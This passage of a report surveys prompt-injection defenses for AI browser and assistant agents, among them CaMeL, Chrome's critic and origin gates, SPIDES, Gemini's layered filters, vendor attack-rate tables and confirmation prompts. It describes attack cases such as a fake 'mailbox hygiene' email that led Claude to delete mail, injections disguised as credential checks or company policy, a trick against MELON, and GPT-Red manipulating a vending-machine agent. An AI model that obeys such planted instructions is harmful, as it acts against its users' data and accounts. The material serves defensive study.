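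The built-in browser is a compromise between the two approaches. It runs on the user's computer but keeps its cookies separate from Chrome's, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. ChatGPT can use it to download files, which it can't do in Atlas.

Anthropic's equivalent in Claude Cowork makes the separation easy to undo. When the browser first opens, Anthropic offers to import cookies from the user's regular browser so that the user stays signed in. The user can choose which sites to include, but all of them are selected by default. Accepting the default selection gives the new browser most of the old one's exposure.

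### Was the trade worth it?

Anthropic's point about missing connectors is sound. If a supplier's portal has no programming interface, a company that has to enter invoices there may have no way to automate the work except through a browser, however cautious the agent vendor is.

However, this only justifies giving the agent access to the portal. A separate browser signed in only to the portal would do the same work, and an attack could then affect only the portal. If that browser ran on the user's computer, as OpenAI's built-in one does, it could normally reach the company's internal network too. The user's existing logins mostly add convenience, since the user doesn't have to sign in again and can hand over a half-finished task.

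Vendors also have agents use existing logins on sites that have connectors. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the separate browser for public pages but lists Gmail and Salesforce among the sites to use through the extension, even though ChatGPT agent could already connect to Gmail as an app. A connector is often safer than a browser session because it can offer a few specific functions, while the website offers everything the account can do. OpenAI tells users of the cloud browser to prefer a connector when it supports the task.

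People may not use an agent that keeps asking them to log in and enter two-factor codes. But for an account such as email, which can be used to reset the passwords of most others, signing in once to a separate browser seems a minor inconvenience compared with the risk of leaving the account open to every task. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent and ran it on signed-in sessions for a year, concludes that general-purpose autonomous browsing is fundamentally unsafe and that developers should build specialized agents whose limits they enforce in code.

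Businesses can already get partial isolation with Claude in Chrome. On Enterprise plans, an administrator can restrict the extension to a list of approved domains. If the list contains only a supplier's portal, a malicious instruction planted there can't send the agent to the user's email account, even though Chrome is still signed in to it. The restriction is opt-in, and it protects less as the list grows.

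## Did Google ship the CaMeL design it published?

Google shipped only a small part of CaMeL. In Chrome's browser agent, a component that never reads web pages checks each action before it happens, which is the one idea borrowed from CaMeL. Google left out the parts that gave CaMeL its guarantees. Gemini in Gmail and Docs relies mostly on training, classifiers and confirmation prompts, with a few fixed rules added.

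### How CaMeL handles a request

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model acts and a quarantined model reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the weakness in that pattern that CaMeL fixes. In his example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

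CaMeL keeps track of those values. Willison works through a simpler request, in which the user wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with one line to fetch the email, one to extract Bob's address and one to send the reminder.
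2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns something in the form of an email address. The interpreter notes that this value came from the email, so it is untrusted too.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for the mail tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

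A hidden instruction in the email to forward the inbox has no effect, because the privileged model finished the program before anything read the email. A hidden false address for Bob is more effective because it changes the result of step 3, but the interpreter then stops at step 4 and asks the user whether to proceed.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of the simulated assistant tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. An undefended agent also fails some of those tasks, so CaMeL lowers the completion rate by less than 33 percentage points.

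The DeepMind researchers did not claim to have solved prompt injection. They wrote that someone has to specify and maintain the policies, and that users get tired of approval requests. Willison, who called CaMeL the first mitigation to claim strong guarantees, was nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies. Tallam and Miller add that a company with hundreds of tools would need hundreds of policy functions, which would soon become inconsistent. They also estimate that a quarantined model would take more than ten seconds to read ten emails, but they assume the speed of GPT-4, so the delay matters less now.

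CaMeL also doesn't prevent every leak. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for every unit of a secret number, whoever runs the page can learn the number by counting the visits.

### Gemini in Workspace

Three months after the CaMeL paper, Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which describes how the company protects the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, its office suite. The strategy has several layers, none of which is an interpreter or a system of labels.

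The innermost layer is Gemini 2.5's training, which included examples of attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find more of them. Separate classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions before Gemini uses them to answer. Gemini can leave out a flagged email and use the rest, but if the classifiers flag everything, it gives no answer, and according to Google's help page the user sees a warning about security risks. Google also surrounds the content with reminders to do what the user asked and ignore any instructions in the content.

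Other layers act on what Gemini produces. Gemini's output filter blocks images from external addresses, which are a common means of leaking data. It also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious and shows a note in their place. For some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, Gemini asks the user to confirm.

Of these defenses, only the image rule clearly counts as isolation, because it holds no matter what the model writes. The link filter is weaker because Google has to recognize a bad link, and an attacker can register a new domain with no reputation. The training, classifiers and reminders are model-level defenses. If Gemini handled the request about Bob, the model choosing the actions would read the email, and safety would depend on the classifier catching the planted text or the training making the model ignore it.

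By April 2026 Google had more fixed rules in place. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that governs confirmations, link cleaning and "tool chaining". Gavish does not give the chaining rules, but they presumably restrict which tools Gemini may use one after another, for instance by blocking outgoing mail after Gemini opens a stranger's document. A rule like that would be the closest thing in Workspace to CaMeL, but much cruder, because it would track only the order of the tool calls and not the data that went into them.

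Gavish values these rules largely because engineers can change a configuration faster than they can retrain a model. Google tests each improvement by attacking Workspace apps with and without it. Gavish says training has reduced the success rate of attacks but gives no figures.

### What Chrome checks before the agent acts

Google came closer to CaMeL in Chrome. Parker's December 2025 post describes the design behind auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini open sites and click for the user. In mid-January, Bawa's *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026) still described the rollout of the new protections as still to come. Auto browse launched on January 28, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

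Suppose a user asks the agent to add the ingredients from a recipe site to a cart at an online grocer. A Gemini model, the planner, reads the recipe page and proposes the next action. Google trains the planner on known attacks and marks page text so that the planner gives it less weight than the user's instructions. But the planner still reads the comments strangers have left under the recipe, and one of them contains an instruction to open the user's webmail.

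The User Alignment Critic is a second Gemini model that reviews every action the planner proposes. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it judges only whether the action serves the user's goal. If the user asked for a grocery order, for example, the critic should veto opening webmail. After a veto, the critic sends feedback to the planner, which tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

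Chrome's design gives each task two sets of origins, one that Gemini may only read and one where it may also click and type. The recipe site would go in the first set and the grocer in the second. Chrome would hide embedded frames from any other origin, such as an ad network, so the model would not see their text. A gating function that does not read web content decides which origins belong in each set. Even if a comment on the recipe page misdirected the planner, it could not get the agent into the user's bank.

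Chrome applies a fixed rule that restricts URLs written by the model to known, public ones. This fairly strict form of egress control is meant to stop the agent from leaking data through web addresses.

A classifier runs alongside the planner, checks every page for prompt injection, and blocks actions based on any content it flags. Parker concedes that it cannot catch everything.

Users provide the last check. Chrome asks for permission before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, or signs in with a saved password. The model never sees the password. Parker is more cautious about purchases, messages and other consequential actions, saying that the agent "will try to pause" and ask. Checking a site against the list follows a fixed rule, but recognizing that a button on an unfamiliar site completes a purchase takes judgment, and Google says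 it is still improving the accuracy of that recognition.

### CaMeL and Chrome compared

Google says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic. That is fair, because all three keep a component away from the attacker's text. In CaMeL that component writes the plan, but in Chrome it only reviews a plan from a model more exposed to that text.

| | CaMeL | Chrome's published design |
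|---|---|---|
| When the planner plans | Once, before anything reads untrusted data | Before each action, after reading the page |
| What the planner reads | The user's request | The request and web pages |
| What approves an action | Ordinary code applying a written policy | A Gemini model, plus fixed rules for some sites and URLs |
| What the check knows about the data | The source and permitted readers of each value | Only what the action's metadata shows |
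| Where data may go | Decided for each value | Decided for each task, by site |
| What happens after a refusal | The user approves the action or it does not run | The planner tries again or returns control to the user |

The request about Bob shows why the missing labels matter. If the user makes it in Chrome with webmail open, the planner reads the email, picks up the false address and proposes a message to it. The critic can check that the user asked to write to Bob and that the action is a message, but it has no record that the address came from a stranger's text, so it may well approve. The origin sets don't help either, because the whole task takes place on the webmail site. The confirmation prompt is then the only remaining safeguard.

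CaMeL might also prompt the user, but only when the address was unknown. Chrome doesn't have the labels needed to separate risky messages from safe ones this way, so it has to aim to ask before every message. People would probably read CaMeL's prompts more carefully because they would see fewer of them.

The critic is also a model, so it makes mistakes. Parker correctly says that no one can poison it "directly from the web", but a fooled planner still writes the action that the critic judges. The feedback after a veto could help that planner find a version that passes. However, unlike CaMeL, the critic works on any website without anyone writing a policy for that site.

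By the definitions used here, the critic is a model-level defense that is on by default. The origin sets are only partly model-level. A model decides which origins are relevant, but browser code enforces the sets, so the planner's output can't override them.

### The origin gate since launch

Parker wrote that Chrome's first version was a simpler gate than the full design and tracked only the read-writable set, because Google couldn't judge the right balance before seeing how the limits affected people's tasks. With a single set, Chrome can't let the agent read a site without also letting it type there, unless it leaves reading unrestricted. In the recipe example, Chrome would have to either let the agent post data to the recipe site or leave the site outside the gate.

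Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), researchers at the University of Washington, tested seven agentic browsers at about the time auto browse launched. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* examines whether a malicious page could use the agent to steal content from another site's page embedded in a frame. The researchers completed the attack on OpenAI's Atlas. For Chrome with Gemini, they showed only that the preconditions existed, so a theft would still need a successful prompt injection. This result is consistent with Chrome not yet hiding unrelated frames from the model, but the tests don't establish the cause. Google acknowledged the report.

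In a June 2026 copy of Chrome's open-source code base, Chromium (2025), the gate on moves between origins and the prompts for sensitive sites are on by default, but the check on whether a new origin is relevant to the task is off.

When the agent tries to move to another site, Chromium's navigation code first checks the employer's rules and then Google's lists of allowed and blocked sites. If neither decides the matter, it checks whether the site is sensitive and, if so, asks the user. If the site is new and not sensitive, the code would next ask Google's servers to approve it, but with the relevance check off, it lets the agent through. Comments in Chromium also describe a "dark launch" mode, in which the browser requests the server's decision but only logs it. Engineers usually build such a mode to measure how often a restriction would disrupt users before they turn it on.

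These defaults suggest that in mid-2026 Google had built the stricter gate but was not yet ready to turn it on for everyone. They don't prove which protections Chrome users have, because Google can change such settings remotely in installed browsers, and its servers may vet an action before the browser receives it.

Later statements don't settle the matter. Bawa's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (April 2026) said the team was tuning the defenses based on real-world use. Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) said Chrome limits an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". That claim is stronger than the June defaults support, and it may reflect a later change or just describe the design. The post does not mention a separate read-only set, so it remains unclear whether Chrome has added one. Kanchwala's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*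 reports that Google has extended auto browse to paying subscribers in India, on Android as well as desktop.

### Why planning first is harder on the web

Google had a good technical reason not to put CaMeL into Chrome unchanged. CaMeL's planner can write its program in advance because its tools are known and each always does the same thing. It doesn't need to see the inbox, for example, to call a function that sends email. On the web, the planner can't predict which sites a search will return, what a shop calls its checkout button or whether a form has a second page, so it has to look at each page to work out what it can do next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that design patterns of this kind gain their security by stopping agents from solving arbitrary tasks, which a general browser agent is meant to do.

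*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further problems with using information-flow control in a browser. Software can work out labels for an email from its sender and recipients, but a web page comes with little more than its origin. A single shop page can contain the shop's own prices, a stranger's review and the user's saved card. Browser tools are also too general for simple policies, because the same click command can follow a link or delete an account, and the software around the agent can't predict which.

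SPIDES, released in October 2026 by a team at Microsoft and two European research institutes, tries to solve both problems. The agent looks at each page and chooses one action at a time, as in Chrome, instead of planning everything in advance. But SPIDES first replaces the risky parts of the page with placeholders.

The website's operator labels parts of the page in its HTML. The user keeps a list of operators they trust to do this, and SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted. The agent's context also has a label, made up of an integrity value *I* and a set of permitted readers *R*. The context starts out trusted and readable by everyone, and its label can only become stricter. SPIDES hides any text that would make the label stricter, but the agent can reveal that text if it needs to. Revealing text with the label (*I′*, *R′*) makes the context untrusted if *I′* is untrusted,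 and limits its readers to *R* ∩ *R′*, those in both sets.

Before each action, SPIDES checks the labels:

- Clicks, page visits and form submissions on a trusted site might use the user's account, so they go ahead only if nothing untrusted has influenced them.
- Actions that merely send data, such as typing into a form without submitting it, go ahead if nothing untrusted has influenced them or if the destination is a permitted reader.
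- SPIDES always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

If an action fails its label check, the user has to approve it. Suppose the user asks for a pair of headphones, and a review on the shop's page contains planted instructions. The agent sees the name, the price and a placeholder for the review, and it can order the headphones without approval. If the order depends on the latest review being good, the agent has to reveal the review's text or a quarantined model's verdict on it. It then needs the user's approval to click on anything in the shop.

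### Does it work?

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In the 50 attacks that used planted instructions, the test software simulated the worst case by replacing the main model's choice with the actions the attacker wanted once the text reached that model. No attack succeeded with any of the five models. Because the rules don't depend on how the model behaves, this result mainly confirms that the rules cover these attacks and that the code enforces them.

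Between 53% and 73% of the attacks got past SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built to stop agents from carrying data between sites. Many of the attacks were outside SOPGuard's scope, since nearly half stayed within one site and half aimed at actions such as unauthorized purchases. The result still shows how much harm agents can do without carrying data between sites, for example by posting private account details in a public comment on the same site.

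The effect on ordinary tasks varied by model. These completion rates combine the separate results that Zverev and colleagues report for two types of task:

| Model | No defense | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages from the model, which had led safety classifiers to block some tasks. The other three models whose scores changed lost 5 to 11 points, which seems a modest loss for stopping every attack. The estimated token cost roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

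The test's assumptions hide larger drawbacks. Every label in the test was correct, but real websites don't have these labels, because SPIDES introduced them. Zverev and colleagues optimistically compare them to accessibility information, which many sites already provide. Mistakes in accessibility markup inconvenience some visitors, but a wrong label can let an attacker in. The test also assumed that the user judges every approval request correctly. SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

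SPIDES shows that information-flow control can work for browser agents if websites cooperate. Google could start without waiting for other websites, because it makes Chrome and runs Gmail and Docs, where it often knows which text came from outside. Chrome could treat every other site as untrusted, though the agent would need many more approvals on those sites.

The difficulty of the open web doesn't explain why Google didn't use CaMeL in Workspace. Gemini's tools there do specific things, such as deleting a calendar event, and an email already lists its sender and recipients. CaMeL was designed with this kind of assistant in mind. Google may have decided that the policies would be too hard to maintain or that users would see too many approval prompts, the two drawbacks its researchers had named.

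## How well do trained models and classifiers hold without isolation?

Gemini in Workspace depends mostly on training and classifiers. By late 2026, such defenses were stopping nearly every attack in some of the vendors' own tests. More attacks get through when an attacker can retry hundreds of times, and researchers who designed attacks for particular defenses have broken almost all the defenses they tested.

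### The main defenses

The most basic defense is training. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behavior, to teach Claude to recognize and refuse them. Whenever a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library that it uses to train later models and their detectors.

Marking untrusted text takes less work because it changes only the prompt. Spotlighting sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the prompt, for example with special delimiters. Microsoft uses it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. Neither technique can guarantee that the model treats the marked text as untrusted.

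Probes are small detectors that read a model's internal activations. In Claude's browser products, they check each tool result, such as the text of a page or an email, before the model acts on it. When a probe flags a result, Claude may only get a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, check with the user. The action-checking classifier then blocks actions that don't match the user's request. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both the probes on the way in and the classifier on the way out. That should help against crude attacks, but planted text that passes for a normal part of the task could plausibly get past both.

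OpenAI also uses one model to find attacks on another. In December 2025, OpenAI described how this worked for its Atlas browser:

1. An attacker model writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns everything the agent thought and did.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before submitting a final version. Reinforcement learning rewards it for attacks that work.
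4. OpenAI trains the agent against the successful attacks and ships the new version.

The attacker sees the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders, so it should learn faster than they can. It found the attack that made the agent resign on its user's behalf, and OpenAI sent a retrained model to all Atlas users. The company didn't say how often attacks succeeded before or after the update, but Atlas did badly in the tests Wang and colleagues published in 2026.

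### Anthropic's browser results

Anthropic has published a series of success rates for its browser agent. The percentages below are shares of individual attempts.

| Published | Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases covering 29 scenarios | Claude in the pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 tries per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
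| May 2026 | Human red-teamers' attacks in 129 environments, 10 tries each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | The same 129 environments | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Human red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with its November 2025 probes |
| August 2026 | Human red-teamers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

In one successful attack from the August 2025 test, an email posing as an employer's request for "mailbox hygiene" got Claude to delete the user's mail. Anthropic also tried four types of browser-specific attack, such as instructions in invisible form fields or in a tab's title. Its new safeguards cut these attacks' success rate from 35.7% to zero.

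The attacker in the November test combined many techniques already known to work. The safeguards from the pilot lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the new safeguards lowered it to 1.4%.

The attack success rate on the automated test fell close to zero with later models, so Anthropic hired professional red-teamers to find new attacks in more complicated web environments. Anthropic published the results in the system card for Opus 4.8, the safety document released with the model. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of the environments without safeguards and in 3.9% with them.

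The tests changed as well as the models, so the "without safeguards" column is not reliable evidence that Claude became safer, then much more vulnerable, then safer again. The May attacks were harder, and the red-teamers had developed them against Opus 4.7, which may have made them work better on closely related models such as Opus 4.8 than on others. Anthropic also changed how it graded attacks and whether Claude could reason at length before acting. From November on, it counted only attacks that the model saw, so the results for two models can cover different sets of attacks.

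With the safeguards of November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.4% of the time on that month's test and 16.7% of the time on the test reported in August 2026. The later attacks almost entirely bypassed the probes, which lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. Changes in grading and reasoning may explain some of the difference between the tests, but they are unlikely to account for a twelvefold increase.

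Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and they show progress. In the August 2026 results, the rate without safeguards fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. With both probes and the action classifier, the newest models had rates between 0% and 0.3%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest.

Training alone has been less dependable. In the July results, 29.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards, compared with 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. Adding the probes and classifier reduced both rates to zero, so Mythos 5 needed protection beyond its training far more than Sonnet 5 did. VentureBeat pointed out in June 2026 that companies building on Claude through its API don't get those safeguards automatically.

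### Repeated tries

An attacker needs only one success. On a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts. The increase is roughly what independent attempts would produce. If each had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

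These attacks came from a set that Gray Swan had selected because they worked on several models, though Anthropic calls the attempts adaptive. A more tailored attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, did much better. Shade is an automated tool that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, with some human help. For a coding test, it practiced on 40 scenarios with earlier Claude models and then attacked Opus 4.7 in the same scenarios. With safeguards on, Shade succeeded on 0.43% of single attempts, but within 200 attempts it succeeded in 25% of the scenarios.

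Opus 5 resists Shade far better. With probes on, 0.18% of attempts succeeded in the coding test, but those successes broke 4 of the 40 scenarios, so the per-attempt rate alone can understate the risk.

The safeguards also help more on some tasks than on others. When Opus 4.8 operated a desktop through screenshots and clicks, Shade's attacks succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them, a difference Anthropic attributes to chance.

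In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic argues that these tests deliberately favor the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This is a fair point about attacks on one victim, but anyone can subscribe to a browser agent and practice on their own account, where failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) shows that this kind of practice works. The attacking model, GPT-Red, targeted an AI-run vending machine, built by Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. It first refined its attacks on a simulated copy of the agent. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real one, getting an expensive item repriced at 50 cents, making the agent order new stock to sell at the same price, and canceling another customer's order.

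### What OpenAI and Google publish

VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's 31.5% was the highest injection rate any leading lab published in spring 2026, and rightly counted this in Anthropic's favor. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI disclosed only one robustness score, which covered known attacks arriving through connectors. The score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for the previous model.

In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, but that rate is of little use for judging an agent that reads strangers' web pages. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a 0.21% success rate for indirect attacks on the newer GPT-6 Astra.

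Gray Swan provides a partial outside check. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, describe the public competition on which Gray Swan built its newer benchmark. These results give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Anthropic's July report, 1,130 attacks | OpenAI's September report, 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
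| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5% |

Sol's rate differs between the columns because the second set contains more attacks, including some from a later round. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are therefore not directly comparable. The ranking of models also depends on the test. Luna was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models against GPT-Red but the least robust against Gray Swan's attacks.

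Gray Swan's tests cover coding, computer use and tool use, and OpenAI's internal rate is an average over its own set of attacks. Neither company's figures are for a whole OpenAI browser product.

Google publishes less. VentureBeat found that the Gemini 3 launch materials claimed better resistance to prompt injection but gave no attack success rate, and Gavish's April 2026 account of Workspace gave none either. In an older Google result for Gemini 2.0, letting the attacker adapt raised the success rate against its defenses in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek. That is useful evidence about attackers, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how often Gemini in Chrome fails today.

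### The case against fixed tests

The best evidence that fixed tests mislead comes from researchers at several of the same companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

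The attacks used ordinary methods adapted to each defense. In a typical attack, a program proposes some planted texts, scores how well each one works, and uses the best to write the next batch. More than 500 people also looked for attacks by hand in a contest run for the study.

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the attacks that came with the AgentDojo benchmark. Adaptive search raised the success rate above 95% against both. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, which doesn't help here because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

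Training on known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, went from 2% on fixed attacks to 96%.

Filters that read text for signs of an attack did only slightly better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor and Meta's PromptGuard, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Meta had reported that PromptGuard and a second guardrail together cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. One attack that got past a filter was a note saying that company policy required the agent to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. The note looks like routine office procedure, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also block many real notes. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

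The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from planted text. An attacker who knew how MELON worked wrote an injection that told the agent to ignore the injected text when summarizing, which raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

People were still better attackers than programs. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded on every test.

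These results don't translate directly into rates for current products. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and often gave it feedback that outsiders wouldn't have, such as a filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken with any amount of effort, and they did not test Anthropic's probes or OpenAI's newer training. The study does show that a low score on old attacks doesn't establish safety against new ones, though buyers might still assume so from a vendor's table. Anthropic cites the study for this reason and now refreshes its tests.

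### Does continuous retraining answer it?

Vendors reply that they can keep making new training sets if fixed ones become outdated. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how the company does this by running automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Anthropic's growing library serves the same purpose.

Nasr and colleagues say that training a model against attacks that keep improving along with it has produced meaningful robustness in other areas of machine learning. They add that this training protects only against the kinds of attack used in it.

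GPT-Red is a large-scale attempt at such training. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for breaking them and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks. OpenAI says the training used as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to help train GPT-5.6.

In a copy of the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. This weakens the earlier finding that people outperform automated attackers, although the two tests were different.

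The training also seems to carry over to outside attacks. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, while that of Gray Swan's attacks fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. One measure counts single queries and the other allows 15 attempts. Still, we would expect this pattern if training helped most against the attacker used in it and somewhat less against others.

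This is better than the training defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and it supports much of the vendors' case. But in the coding test, single attack attempts succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.7, both with and without safeguards. Anthropic accepted this partly because Opus 4.8 raised fewer false alarms about harmless content. Robustness competes with other goals, so someone who relies on training for protection can become less safe by upgrading.

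Retraining also happens after someone has found an attack. Users may never notice an attack if the vendor finds it first, but retraining protects only the later victims if a criminal does. Some attacks also give the model little to learn from, such as the false claims of approval that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used, which look the same as true ones.

### How much a zero is worth

After the Opus 5 results, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The results are a real achievement, because the attacks in that test had recently worked on nearly a third of attempts against an unprotected Opus 4.8, and none worked on Opus 5 with safeguards on. Many real attackers do little more than copy known techniques, and they will probably fail against the current product.

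The result of 0 successes in 129 environments is much weaker evidence about new attacks. Even if those environments were a random sample of everything Claude will encounter, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with attacks working in up to 2.3% of environments. They are not a random sample. The attacks also weren't tailored to Opus 5, because red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7, and a public bounty for attacks on the new model was still in preparation when Anthropic published the result. A real attacker would study the product people are using and keep whatever worked.

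No attacks in the test from the pilot period succeed against Anthropic's current models, even without safeguards. But some attacks in the harder test that replaced it still work on those models when they have no safeguards.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with current safeguards, but warns that new attacks could still steal data. It strongly advises against using the extension for financial accounts, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data, and recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts.

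## Can confirmation prompts take the place of isolation?

If an agent has to ask before acting, the user can still stop an attack that gets past training and classifiers. This works fairly well for rare actions that are easy to describe, such as payments. But people approve nearly all routine requests, and during 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began handing those approvals to a second model. Neither a tired user nor a second model can set a fixed limit as isolation does.

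### What a prompt assumes

A confirmation prompt enforces a pause, because the software holds the action until the user clicks. After that, protection depends on the user, who has to be paying attention and to see and understand what the action will really do.

Coding agents usually show the command they want to run, but the command may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 incident reports in that study, 105 involved a weakness in user review. Approval was automatic in 80 of them and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports counted in both groups. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products are a raw command on one line. Products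 show file edits more clearly, with the old and new text side by side.

The prompt also has to come before the action. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project included a settings file containing an attacker's command, and Claude Code ran the command at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such files.

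### Commands, purchases and Watch Mode

Claude Code originally asked before every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

Browser agents ask for approval less often, and their requests are easier to judge than a request to run a shell command. OpenAI's cloud browser asks before it opens a new site, though the user can turn this off, and again before a booking, a payment or another action that is hard to reverse. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the desktop app also explains what sensitive information it would share, with whom and why. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* lists three actions that need approval even on a site the user has chosen to always allow: downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information and granting authorizations. But as with Chrome's confirmations,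 the software first has to recognize that an action is consequential.

Watch Mode, which OpenAI used in Atlas, required the user to be present rather than to click a prompt. On sensitive sites, the agent worked only while its tab was active and paused if the user moved away, according to a copy of Dane Stuckey's launch statement on the website of the crypto exchange OKX. Watch Mode could check that the tab was in view but not that anyone was reading it, and an agent may send a message before a person can object.

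Requiring the user to keep a tab in view also removed much of the reason to use an agent. In Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us*, the tester asked Atlas to collect contact details from a week of email, but it worked only while the Gmail tab was in view. The tester wanted to do something else in the meantime and wrote that this "kind of ruined the point". OpenAI's cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer and pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

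### What users do with the prompts

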